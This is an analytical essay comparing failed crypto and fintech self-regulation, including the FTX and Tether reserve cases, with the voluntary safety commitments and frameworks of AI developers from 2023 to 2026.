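# What failed self-regulation in crypto suggests about voluntary AI lab commitments

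## What crypto firms and AI labs have promised

Under self-regulation, an industry's firms write their own rules and usually enforce them. The simplest form is the voluntary commitment, a firm's public promise to do something no law requires. Cryptocurrency companies, and the financial technology ("fintech") companies that move ordinary money through apps, relied on such promises in the 2010s and early 2020s, while lawmakers were still deciding which rules applied to them. AI labs, the developers of the most capable AI models, began relying on them in 2023 and in most places still do.

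The two industries sell very different things, but crypto is a useful comparison because several of its best-known firms failed. Bankruptcy trustees, prosecutors and journalists then went through the files and compared the firms' conduct with their promises. No leading AI developer has yet gone through a bankruptcy that exposed its files in this way.

### What the firms do with customers' money

A crypto exchange is a marketplace where people buy and sell crypto tokens. Most customers leave their tokens and cash with the exchange. It keeps the tokens in wallets whose secret keys it controls and records each customer's share in its own database, so the balance on a customer's screen is a claim on the company. A stablecoin issuer sells tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. It puts the dollar it receives for each token into bank deposits or short-term government debt, keeps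 the interest, and promises to pay the dollar back on request. A fintech intermediary connects an app that shows customers their balances to a bank that holds many customers' money in one pooled account. The intermediary keeps the ledger of how much each customer owns.

In each arrangement, a firm pools other people's money where they cannot see it. Firms have responded with two kinds of promise. One is asset segregation, which means keeping customers' assets apart from the firm's own so that the firm's creditors cannot take them. The other is disclosure, often called proof of reserves, a term that covers any report or cryptographic method meant to show that a crypto firm holds the assets it owes its customers.

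The value of a disclosure depends on what the outside accountant did. An attestation is an outside firm's report on one specific statement, often as of a single date. Suppose an issuer has 100 million one-dollar tokens in circulation and hires an accounting firm to confirm that its accounts held at least $100 million at the close of business on March 31. The attestation can be accurate even if the issuer borrowed $30 million on March 30 and returned it on April 1. An audit is a broader outside examination of a firm's full accounts, or of its compliance with a standard, carried out under professional rules. An auditor examining the issuer's full year should find the loan, along with the issuer's other debts and its dealings with companies that its owners control.

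The same distinction applies to AI. A third-party evaluator, an outside organization that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety practices, might report that one version of a model gave no useful help with a biological weapon in a given set of tests. That report would resemble an attestation. In an audit, the evaluator would check whether the developer had followed its whole safety policy over the year, including for models it uses only in-house.

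### Five failures, 2018 to 2024

In January 2018, hackers stole tokens worth roughly $530 million from Coincheck, a Japanese exchange that had kept them in a wallet connected to the internet. This is the mildest case here because Coincheck compensated its customers and survived under a new owner.

Wirecard, a German payments company and a member of the country's leading stock index, admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency within days. Its auditor had approved its accounts for years.

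TerraUSD, the stablecoin of the Terra network, collapsed in May 2022. Its price depended mainly on holders' right to swap each token for a dollar's worth of a sister token, Luna, rather than on the usual full reserve of dollars. When holders rushed to use that right, the surge in new Luna destroyed the value of both tokens, erasing about $40 billion of market value in little more than a week.

The exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw their money and it could not pay them. Billions of dollars of their deposits had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled.

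Synapse, an American fintech intermediary, filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. Its ledger did not match its partner banks' records. More than 100,000 people lost access to their accounts, and the court's trustee estimated that $65 million to $96 million was missing.

A theft, an accounting fraud, a flawed design, a misuse of deposits and a broken ledger are very different problems, and a safeguard against one would often not have prevented another. For example, a flawless report on Coincheck's reserves the day before the theft would not have shown customers whether its wallet was secure.

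### What AI developers have signed

The first large set of AI promises came on July 21, 2023, when the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The companies would test the security of their models before release, share information on managing risks and invest in cybersecurity, according to the privacy advocacy group EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) also lists commitments to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it), develop watermarks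 for AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do. The companies could keep nearly all of these commitments and still release whatever they liked.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, with sixteen signatories: the seven White House companies plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories commit to set thresholds at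 which a severe risk becomes intolerable and to explain how they will stay below them. They also promise not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep the risk under the threshold.

That last clause is the most demanding promise any AI company has made in a joint text, but it leaves the companies some discretion. A signatory will go ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", so the companies judge the risks themselves. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. They must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in judging the risks, so a company could comply by explaining that outsiders take no part.

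The frameworks put the Seoul text into practice. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the first company policy appeared in September 2023, before the summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories as having published such a policy by December 2025. Of the other eight, six had published none, IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on devices.

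Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments, a term used in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a chemical or biological weapon, the developer must tighten its security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. The frameworks differ considerably in what they require after the most serious finding. Meta's requires development to stop at its critical level. NVIDIA's requires an independent committee to approve a detailed risk assessment at its highest level, and the company's own AI ethics committee would qualify. xAI's framework opens by referring to thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

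METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) has a count of which elements appear where:

| Element of the framework | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
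| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |

Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI are the four companies that set no conditions for halting development, even though all four signed the Seoul text, in which they agreed not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain. Every company did write down how it would revise its policy, and several have since revised theirs.

There is evidence that the frameworks influence decisions. In 2025 several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues treat this as the if-then mechanism at work, which seems fair. The companies still released the models, though, so these episodes did not test the harder part of the promise, which is to withhold a model. Bengio and colleagues also found few outside assessments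 of whether developers comply with their frameworks, no standardized external audits, and, in earlier research on voluntary commitments, uneven fulfillment.

The newest text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on November 9, 2026. Its list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs). The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated November 10, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits Sakana AI. The Dutch version and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*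 (2026) both include "verification" among the matters needing urgent results, but the Canadian version does not.

Developers who signed the Paris Call promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but the same sentence qualifies this twice, with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". They will build mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Unlike the Seoul text, the Paris Call sets no condition under which a company must use these mechanisms and no deadline for any of the work. Signatories also agree to share information on serious incidents, but commit only to "exploring" whether they need a cooperation mechanism for doing so.

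The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Of the seven companies at the White House in 2023, only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Google and Meta still have voluntary commitments under the Seoul text and their own frameworks. The US government's absence may matter more, because signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize, and the home government of the three largest American signatories has not joined.

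### When a commitment holds

A commitment holds, in the sense that matters here, if the firm does the costly thing when doing so hurts, and outsiders can tell.

Most evidence that a firm kept its promise is weak, because the firm had little reason to break it at the time. A crypto exchange that leaves customers' tokens alone during a boom, when it has plenty of cash, has shown very little. Its promise is tested when using those tokens would rescue an affiliated company. An AI lab faces a similar test when its model crosses a capability threshold, the safeguards are not ready, and a competitor is about to release something similar. A promise to invest in cybersecurity may never be tested this way, because almost any amount of spending will satisfy it.

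A promise nobody can check does little for the people relying on it, even if the firm keeps it. Customers cannot tell a careful exchange from a reckless one, so the careful one bears the cost of its precautions without earning extra trust. Vague wording, like secrecy, prevents people from checking a promise. If a developer promises outside testing "where appropriate" and then does none, an observer cannot tell whether it broke its word.

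Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reaches a similar standard using three conditions of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. Rost judges that the labs' voluntary commitments fail all three because the labs write the standards, run the evaluations and interpret the results, but credits the labs with building more safety infrastructure than any law required. The verdict on the first condition looks too harsh, since Rost also describes the UK government's AI Security Institute testing some models before release with the labs' consent. But the institute cannot compel access or block a release, so the commitments still fail the other two conditions.

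Whether a firm keeps a commitment therefore depends on more than its sincerity. Seven parts of a self-regulatory scheme also matter, and each has a rough counterpart in AI. One is the self-regulatory organization (SRO), an industry body that sets rules for its members and can discipline them, sometimes using powers granted by law. Another is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to favor the regulated industry's interest over the public's.

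| Part | In crypto and fintech | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Industry codes, terms of service | Joint commitments, safety frameworks |
| Check | Attestations, proof of reserves, audits | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Checker | An accounting firm, usually one the company hires | The developer's own staff, third-party evaluators |
| Supervising body | SROs, financial regulators | Industry forums, government institutes that test by agreement |
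| Penalty | Fines, expulsion, loss of a license | Mainly bad publicity, with fines under a few new laws |
| Influence | Lobbying and political donations, with capture as the danger | The same |
| Law | Licensing and reserve requirements | Disclosure requirements, such as California's SB 53 |

A scheme can be strong in one part and still fail because another is weak. FTX's terms of service clearly stated that customers kept title to their tokens, but no outside check caught the transfers to Alameda. A major accounting firm audited Wirecard and a national regulator oversaw it, but €1.9 billion was still missing.

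## Industry codes and who signs them

Self-regulation usually begins with a code of conduct. A trade association drafts one, often in working groups of its members, and each firm that joins agrees to follow it. The association must then decide how members will show that they comply and what to do about those that don't. Crypto associations published several codes in 2018 and 2019, when few countries had rules written for exchanges. These codes had mostly sensible clauses on customers' assets but provided few ways to check whether members followed them.

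### Three crypto codes

CryptoUK, a British trade body, launched in February 2018 with seven founding members, including the exchange Coinbase and the trading platform eToro. AFP's *UK cryptocurrency firms launch trade body* (2018) describes its code as the industry's first in Britain. Under CryptoUK's *Code of Conduct*, members commit to keep customers' government-issued money separate from the company's own, and to make customer funds payable if the firm becomes insolvent. For customer funds not in use for trading or transfers, they should hold at least 90% of the private keys in cold storage, on devices with no internet connection. An exchange meeting this target would have been far less exposed to a theft like Coincheck's. However, the segregation clause does not mention customers' tokens, and the code has no clause on conflicts of interest or expulsion.

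Global Digital Finance (GDF), an international industry body, drafted its code in working groups of firms, lawyers, compliance specialists and academics, and held a public consultation before adopting it. The *GDF Code of Conduct* (2018) describes itself as a set of voluntary principles without the force of law. Its section for exchanges, *Principles for Token Trading Platforms* (2021), commits members to safeguard customers' assets and to keep "a sufficiently high proportion" of tokens in cold storage "where appropriate", which leaves the proportion to the exchange. The clause on conflicts is better because it requires a platform to disclose any material conflict or cross-holding between itself and token issuers, intermediaries or funds.

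Members of Global Digital Finance (GDF) showed compliance with its code of conduct by declaring it themselves. *Committing to the GDF Code of Conduct* (2019) describes this procedure, called self-attestation, which involves no outside firm and so is not an attestation in the accounting sense. After a member made its declaration, GDF listed the member in a public register, and the member could then put the GDF logo on its website and marketing. Registration came with membership, which cost between $1,000 and $15,000 a year depending on the company's size. GDF presented registration as a signal that a firm "operates within the highest standards of compliance, professionalism, and accountability". The document sets out no procedure for testing a declaration or for removing a firm from the register.

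The Association for Digital Asset Markets (ADAM), an American group, came closer to an SRO. Ten trading and custody firms founded it in 2018, and its members wrote a 12-page code, published in November 2019. Vopni, an executive at the trading firm Hudson River Trading who presented ADAM to a federal advisory committee in 2020, said firms had to be "willing and able" to sign the code to join. A firm that broke it could lose its membership after a board-level review, according to The Block's *Crypto trading alliance ADAM issues code of conduct*. But no regulator had given ADAM any powers. Jonah Crane, who helped draft the code, acknowledged in Bitcoin Magazine's *Do Bitcoin Companies Need a Code of Conduct?* that the group could not "just declare ourselves as an SRO".

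ADAM's code was also the most demanding on customers' property. In a letter to the US securities regulator, the Association for Digital Asset Markets (2021) said that members providing custody had to keep a complete audit trail of every movement of client property and keep that property "appropriately segregated" from their own. ADAM "encouraged" rather than required members to disclose material conflicts of interest they had not eliminated, and to adopt policies on specific conflicts, including market-making by an affiliate. A market maker stands ready to buy and sell a token at all times, and so trades against the exchange's other customers. ADAM also encouraged outside audits of members' information security, but the letter describes no outside check on whether client money was where it should be.

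| | CryptoUK | Global Digital Finance | ADAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' assets | Segregate government-issued money; keep 90% of keys for idle funds offline | Safeguard assets; keep enough offline "where appropriate" | Segregate all client property; keep a full audit trail |
| Conflicts of interest | No clause | Disclose material conflicts | Encouragement to disclose and manage them |
| Proof of compliance | None beyond membership | The firm's own declaration | The firm's signature |
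| Expulsion | No clause | None in the registration scheme | Possible, after a board-level review |

### FTX on the board

FTX had joined the Association for Digital Asset Markets (ADAM) by April 2021 and took a seat on its board in February 2022. The announcement of the board seat, reprinted by The Tokenizer as *ADAM Board and Membership Expand*, called ADAM the industry's leading "self-regulatory association" and quoted Bankman-Fried as saying that FTX wanted "to set industry best practices". The following month, ADAM assured the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, that every member had agreed to follow its code (Association for Digital Asset Markets, 2022). In the same letter, ADAM urged the CFTC to approve an application from FTX.

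ADAM did not use its expulsion rule against FTX while FTX was in business. Two executives of FTX's American arm sat on ADAM's board until the collapse, when the association quietly removed all reference to FTX and its staff, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried's favorite lobby group is on life support* (2023). Any complaint against FTX would have gone to a board that included its own people. ADAM's chief executive, Michelle Bond, had taken $200,000 a year in consulting fees from an FTX company during the two years before she ran for Congress. Another trade group, the Crypto Council for Innovation, accepted the resignation of FTX's American arm on November 10, 2022, the day before the bankruptcy filing, according to The Block's *FTX.US leaves D.C. crypto advocacy group* (2022).

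The crypto lender BlockFi, which joined ADAM in 2019, went bankrupt shortly after FTX in November 2022. The lending arm of Genesis, whose trading firm was a founding member, followed in January 2023. BlockFi's chief executive, Zac Prince, had told Bitcoin Magazine that membership could become "a stamp of approval of sorts", letting people know that a company would safeguard their funds. ADAM listed FTX, BlockFi and Genesis among its 25 members in April 2021.

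Many other crypto firms also went bankrupt that year, so these bankruptcies do not show that ADAM attracted worse firms than the rest of the industry. Insolvency also does not prove that a firm broke the code. BlockFi and Genesis were lenders hurt by the failures of large borrowers. FTX is the clear case of a breach, because a court has since set out what it did with customers' money.

### What FTX promised and what it did

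In addition to ADAM's code, FTX had its own investor protection principles, which it published in February 2022 and which Crowdfund Insider's *FTX Posts Updated Investor Protection Document* (2022) lists. Under these principles, FTX would hold enough liquid resources to return customers' assets on request, keep wallets secure, maintain ledgers that protected against "misuse or misallocation of customer assets", manage its risks, and avoid or manage conflicts of interest. Its terms of service were more specific, stating that title to a customer's tokens "shall at all times remain with you" and that none of the tokens could be loaned to FTX Trading, the company behind the exchange. On February 9, Bankman-Fried testified to a Senate committee that "as a general principle FTX segregates customer assets from its own assets".

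The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), which settled a CFTC lawsuit and whose findings FTX and Alameda accepted, documents the conduct. When FTX opened in 2019, it had no bank accounts for customer deposits, so it told customers to wire their dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX showed the deposits as credited on customers' screens, but the money often stayed with Alameda. An internal ledger entry tracked these deposits, and its balance at times reached $11 billion. FTX opened accounts for customers' benefit in 2020, but some deposits still went to Alameda.

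Alameda could reach customers' tokens too. FTX's software gave Alameda's account a setting labelled "Allow Negative", which let it keep withdrawing after its balance fell below zero. The setting also exempted Alameda from the automatic liquidation process that FTX advertised as a safety feature. Alameda's borrowing limit was $65 billion. The public did not learn that Alameda could withdraw virtually without limit until December 2022, after FTX's bankruptcy.

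These findings contradict almost every line of the published principles. Alameda used customers' deposits from the exchange's launch, so FTX was already breaking its promise when it joined ADAM, when it published its principles and when Bankman-Fried testified. This differs from the usual picture of a promise that held until FTX came under pressure. The segregation rule in ADAM's code was good, and one outside check of the bank accounts would have exposed the breach.

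The precise wording was of some use afterwards, because the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York could point to a clause that expressly prohibited what Alameda had done. That would have been harder if FTX had promised only to look after assets "where appropriate". A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in June 2026, while he was serving a 25-year sentence. The sentencing judge put customers' losses at about $8 billion, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026).

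### Why weak firms want the badge

Economists would expect a code without compliance checks to attract firms like FTX, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose two exchanges each pay $15,000 a year to join an association, and each can gain up to $2 million of business from customers who trust its logo. One leaves customers' tokens alone, while the other lends them out and earns $5 million a year from doing so. Without checks, the reckless exchange gains the full $2 million and keeps its lending income. The careful exchange may gain less if it already has a good name, since its customers learn little from the logo. Membership is therefore worth more to the reckless exchange, and as more firms like it join, the logo becomes worth less to the other members.

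A related problem, free riding, affects members that joined with good intentions. An industry's reputation is shared, so a firm that skips the expensive parts of the code still benefits from its competitors' compliance. If enough firms do this, the code changes nobody's behavior. An association can fight both problems by inspecting applicants and expelling members that break the code. Both steps cost money, and expulsion also embarrasses the association and loses it a member's dues.

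Andrew King and Michael Lenox looked for these effects in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a study of the American chemical industry. The industry's main trade association had launched a program called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt principles on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. In the years King and Lenox studied, the program had no explicit penalties for members that fell short and did not require outside certification.

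US law required plants to report their toxic releases whether or not their owners belonged to the program, which gave King and Lenox an unusually good measure of pollution. They tracked members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, weighted the releases by toxicity, and compared each plant with what its size and line of business would predict. Firms that polluted more than predicted were more likely to take part, which fits adverse selection. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested they improved more slowly.

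This evidence is observational, and there is a more charitable explanation for who joined. Members tended to be large, well-known companies, which may have joined because they had more to lose from another Bhopal. The lack of improvement is harder to explain away, since dirtier plants should, if anything, have had more easy ways to cut pollution. However, the finding applies to codes without sanctions and does not show that a code with inspections and expulsions would also fail.

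### Scoring the White House commitments

Nobody has been able to run the same test on AI companies, because no law required every developer to report comparable safety data before and after the 2023 commitments. The closest substitute uses what companies choose to publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed: the original seven, eight more that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

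The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording, and gave every company a one or a zero on each. To score a one, a company had to have published documentation itself by the end of 2024. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the full team settled the rest. A main source of disagreement was the vagueness of the commitments, which meant that even people who had studied the text closely could not always tell what would satisfy it.

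The average score was 52%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best there, but each met only two of the three indicators.

These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could guard its model weights well, not disclose how, and score zero. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that at least one company publicly met each security indicator, so others could disclose more without helping thieves. This supports the case for more openness, but a zero is still not evidence of poor security, and the 17% figure does not measure how well companies protect their models.

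The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behavior conflicted with them. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point by working with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

The companies that signed the AI commitments were not mainly laggards, unlike those that signed the chemical industry's code. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced AI, had the six highest scores. One likely reason is that the White House announced a short list of prominent companies, whereas GDF offered its logo to any member that declared its own compliance. Another is that large developers publish more, which raises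 their scores under this method. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, their high scores are little evidence of whether signing changed anything.

Later scorecards have covered the safety frameworks, and the marks have been lower. The nonprofit SaferAI assessed twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. These scores measure what the frameworks promise, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on a broader range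 of conduct and policy. In its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade among eight companies, a C+. The graders relied heavily on public material and on what companies chose to tell them.

### Which promises companies keep

The totals matter less than the pattern beneath them. Some of the 30 indicators had nearly universal compliance and others almost none, as these counts from Wang and colleagues show:

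| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Test for every category of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
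| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies scored well on the top row because a developer that wants customers will describe what its model can do, whether or not it has promised the White House. They scored well on the next row because it took little effort. All 16 earned the point for joining a forum just by belonging to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only seven belonged to a forum that passed on information about risks.

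Making a commitment precise improves compliance less than one might hope. The commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws is among the most concrete of the eight, and a company can meet it by adding AI models to an existing bounty program for software bugs. Companies still scored only 34% on average, and eight scored zero. They are unlikely to have kept this commitment without disclosing it, because a bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. The low bounty score is probably better evidence of a neglected promise than the even lower score on model weights.

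Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but that figure overstates the success of this precise commitment, because half of them made no models that generate audio or images, and many of those received the points anyway. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of the body that writes the main technical standard for labelling. They had a specific task and a shared method that they had helped to choose. Apple, which does not sit on the committee, scored zero.

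The signatories also committed "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams and protecting children. Wang and colleagues had to invent minimum standards to score these commitments, and they doubt that ones this general mean much.

FTX's terms of service were precise, and they helped the business by attracting deposits. But keeping them meant giving up billions of dollars that Alameda wanted to spend, and FTX broke them. With most of the high-scoring AI promises, a company benefits from keeping the promise as well as from making it. For example, it gains each time it publishes its model's capabilities. None of the 30 indicators covers the decision to hold back a finished model, where a promise would be more like FTX's because the company earns goodwill by making it but loses revenue by keeping it.

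## Attestations of reserves and safety tests before release

FTX could spend customers' deposits for more than three years because nobody outside the company counted them. An outside count is the obvious remedy, and several crypto firms have paid for one. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, hired an accounting firm in 2017 and a law firm in 2018, and used both reviews to reassure the public that every token was backed by a dollar. US regulators later investigated Tether, so what the reviewers saw can be compared with what was in the accounts on other days.

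### Tether's dollars, day by day

Tether launched its dollar token, USDT, in 2014. The company promised on its website that every token was "always backed 1-to-1 by traditional currency held in our reserves". In a white paper posted in April 2015, it added that it "undergoes regular professional audits".

Tether kept neither promise for most of the next few years, according to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings* of October 2021. The regulator counted government-issued money in accounts that were in Tether's own name or held in trust for it. That money covered the tokens in circulation on 218 of the 791 days between September 2, 2016 and November 1, 2018, or 27.6% of the time. No audit took place. Until at least 2018, Tether tracked its reserves mainly on a spreadsheet that staff updated by hand.

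Much of the missing money was with Bitfinex, a crypto exchange that shared owners with Tether. The same people served as chief executive, chief financial officer and general counsel of both companies. From June 2017, Tether kept part of its reserves in Bitfinex's bank accounts, where they mixed with the exchange's operating money and its customers' deposits. Tether's general counsel held Tether's own main account in trust for it. That account's balance never exceeded $61.5 million that summer, while the number of tokens grew by at least 100 million a month.

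By then there were rumors online that USDT might lose its fixed value. In response, Tether and Bitfinex hired Friedman LLP, a New York accounting firm, to verify Tether's cash as of the evening of September 15, 2017, according to ACAMS's *New York Settlement Outlines Cryptocurrency's Early Banking Odyssey*. Tether chose the date in advance. That day, it opened a new bank account, and Bitfinex transferred $382,064,782 into it.

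| Date in 2017 | Tokens in circulation | Most that Tether's accounts can have held | Share covered, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1 | 214.9 million | $61.5 million | 29% |
| August 1 | 319.4 million | $61.5 million | 19% |
| September 15, before the transfer | 442.5 million | $61.5 million | 14% |
| September 15, after the transfer | 442.5 million | $443.6 million | 100% |

The transfer brought the total to about $1.1 million more than Tether needed, a margin of a quarter of one percent. Friedman's figure could be accurate for that evening without showing how much Tether had held that morning. The New York attorney general, who investigated both companies separately, concluded that no reader would reasonably have understood that the cash had just arrived, according to The Block's *Bitfinex, Tether settle with New York's Attorney General for $18.5 million*.

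The CFTC described the $382 million as Tether's own reserve funds, which Bitfinex had been holding. Token holders were still at risk, because if Bitfinex had failed on September 14, most of the dollars behind USDT would have been tied up in its bankruptcy.

The law firm's review in 2018 was narrower still. The firm compared the balances of two bank accounts with the number of tokens in circulation on June 1, using information that Tether supplied or that was public on the blockchain. Tether then announced that the firm had confirmed full backing after "a random date balance inspection".

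On November 1, 2018, Tether published a letter from Deltec, its new bank in the Bahamas, confirming that Tether held a dollar for every token. The letter was out of date within a day, because Tether began moving hundreds of millions of dollars to Bitfinex on November 2, according to The Full FX's *Bitfinex and Tether, Fined, Banned, in New York*. Bitfinex had left more than $1 billion of the two companies' money with a payment processor registered in Panama and could not get it back, which their shared chief financial officer called a "liquidity crisis". Tether sent Bitfinex $625 million from its reserves that month. In return, it received an entry in the processor's ledger for money that was probably out of reach. The companies documented this as a loan four months later, and Bitfinex's parent repaid it in January 2021.

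### What a random date would have found

If Friedman had drawn a date at random from the 791 days instead of accepting Tether's, the chance of picking a day with a shortfall would have been 573 in 791, or 72%. With two dates drawn independently, the chance that neither has a shortfall is (218/791)², about 8%, so the chance of finding one rises to 92%. With three dates it is 98%.

These figures assume that someone could pick days from the whole 26 months. Real checks are often close together, and neighboring days resemble each other. Tether's accounts were short for months in the summer of 2017, so a second visit a week after the first would probably have had the same result. Three surprise visits during one well-funded month would have found nothing wrong. A company that has just passed a check may also relax until it expects another. Three visits spread over two years would therefore have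 been much more informative than three in one quarter.

A random review date only helps if the company does not learn of it early enough to move money into the account. Tether's transfer took less than a day, so even 24 hours' notice could have been enough. The reviewer would also need to look at the days before, since a large deposit on the morning of the review would be hard to miss on a bank statement covering the month.

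### Tether's reply, and an audit at last

Tether settled with New York in February 2021 and with the CFTC that October, without admitting wrongdoing. The CFTC penalty was $41 million (CFTC, 2021). In a statement on the CFTC settlement, Tether said the regulator had found only that the reserves were not all in cash and not all in an account in Tether's name, not that the tokens were less than fully backed. It added that it had never failed to satisfy a request to redeem tokens.

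Tether's account is a fair reading of the CFTC's order, which did not find the company insolvent. New York's attorney general went further, concluding that Tether had held no one-to-one reserves for periods from mid-2017 and calling its claim of full dollar backing at all times "a lie". Even on Tether's account, the company had promised something more specific than solvency. On the day of Deltec's letter, it told the public that dollars were "safely deposited in our bank accounts". People who relied on that statement did not know their money was about to be lent to an exchange in trouble.

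Stump (2021), in *Concurring Statement by Commissioner Dawn D. Stump Regarding Tether and Bitfinex Settlement*, agreed that the assurance "was not 100% true, 100% of the time", but worried that the case might give the public the false impression that the CFTC had daily insight into companies that issue stablecoins. The agency had no such insight, though it could punish a false statement after the fact.

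New York's settlement required Tether to report on the composition of its reserves every quarter for two years, as Bloomberg's *Crypto Exchange Bitfinex Settles With New York to End Probe* (2021) noted. Tether has kept publishing quarterly attestations well past that deadline, most recently prepared by the accounting firm BDO Italia. The attestations are costly, so continuing them after the obligation ended counts in Tether's favor.

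The promised audit took until August 13, 2026, more than eleven years after the white paper. KPMG US, part of a Big Four accounting network, gave a clean opinion on the 2025 accounts of Tether International, the company that issues USDT. Investing.com's *Tether completes first full independent audit from KPMG* (2026) quotes an email from KPMG confirming this. Tether had earlier said it could not get an audit because the big firms feared for their reputations and crypto had no standard rules. Commercial pressure may have helped change this, since Tether had been trying to raise up to $20 billion and some investors had declined because there was no audit.

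KPMG's audit found that Tether's reserves exceeded its liabilities by $6.8 billion at the end of 2025. *Tether has the gold* (Roberts, 2026) argues that this should end the suspicion that USDT lacks backing. The audit is much stronger evidence that the money was there on that date than anything Tether had offered before, because it was a full audit and KPMG has its own reputation at stake, but it does not change what happened between 2016 and 2018.

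But Tether has published neither the accounts nor KPMG's opinion letter. KPMG also worked to the standards of the American accountants' professional body, the AICPA, which are normal for a private company. According to The Defiant's *Tether Clears First Full Audit From KPMG Without Publishing the Statements*, KPMG did not use the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of US-listed companies; the GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law, sets those standards for licensed American issuers.

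Sandmark's *KPMG Audited a Tether Entity That Was Not Every Holder's Counterparty* (2026) describes what outsiders still cannot see. The audited company is a subsidiary that became the party owing money to some holders only in late January 2025. The unpublished notes would ordinarily explain how the accounts dealt with that change, what the reserves consist of, and what Tether has set aside for a class action that is still in court. They would also describe dealings with related companies, which are the first thing to check given Tether's history with Bitfinex.

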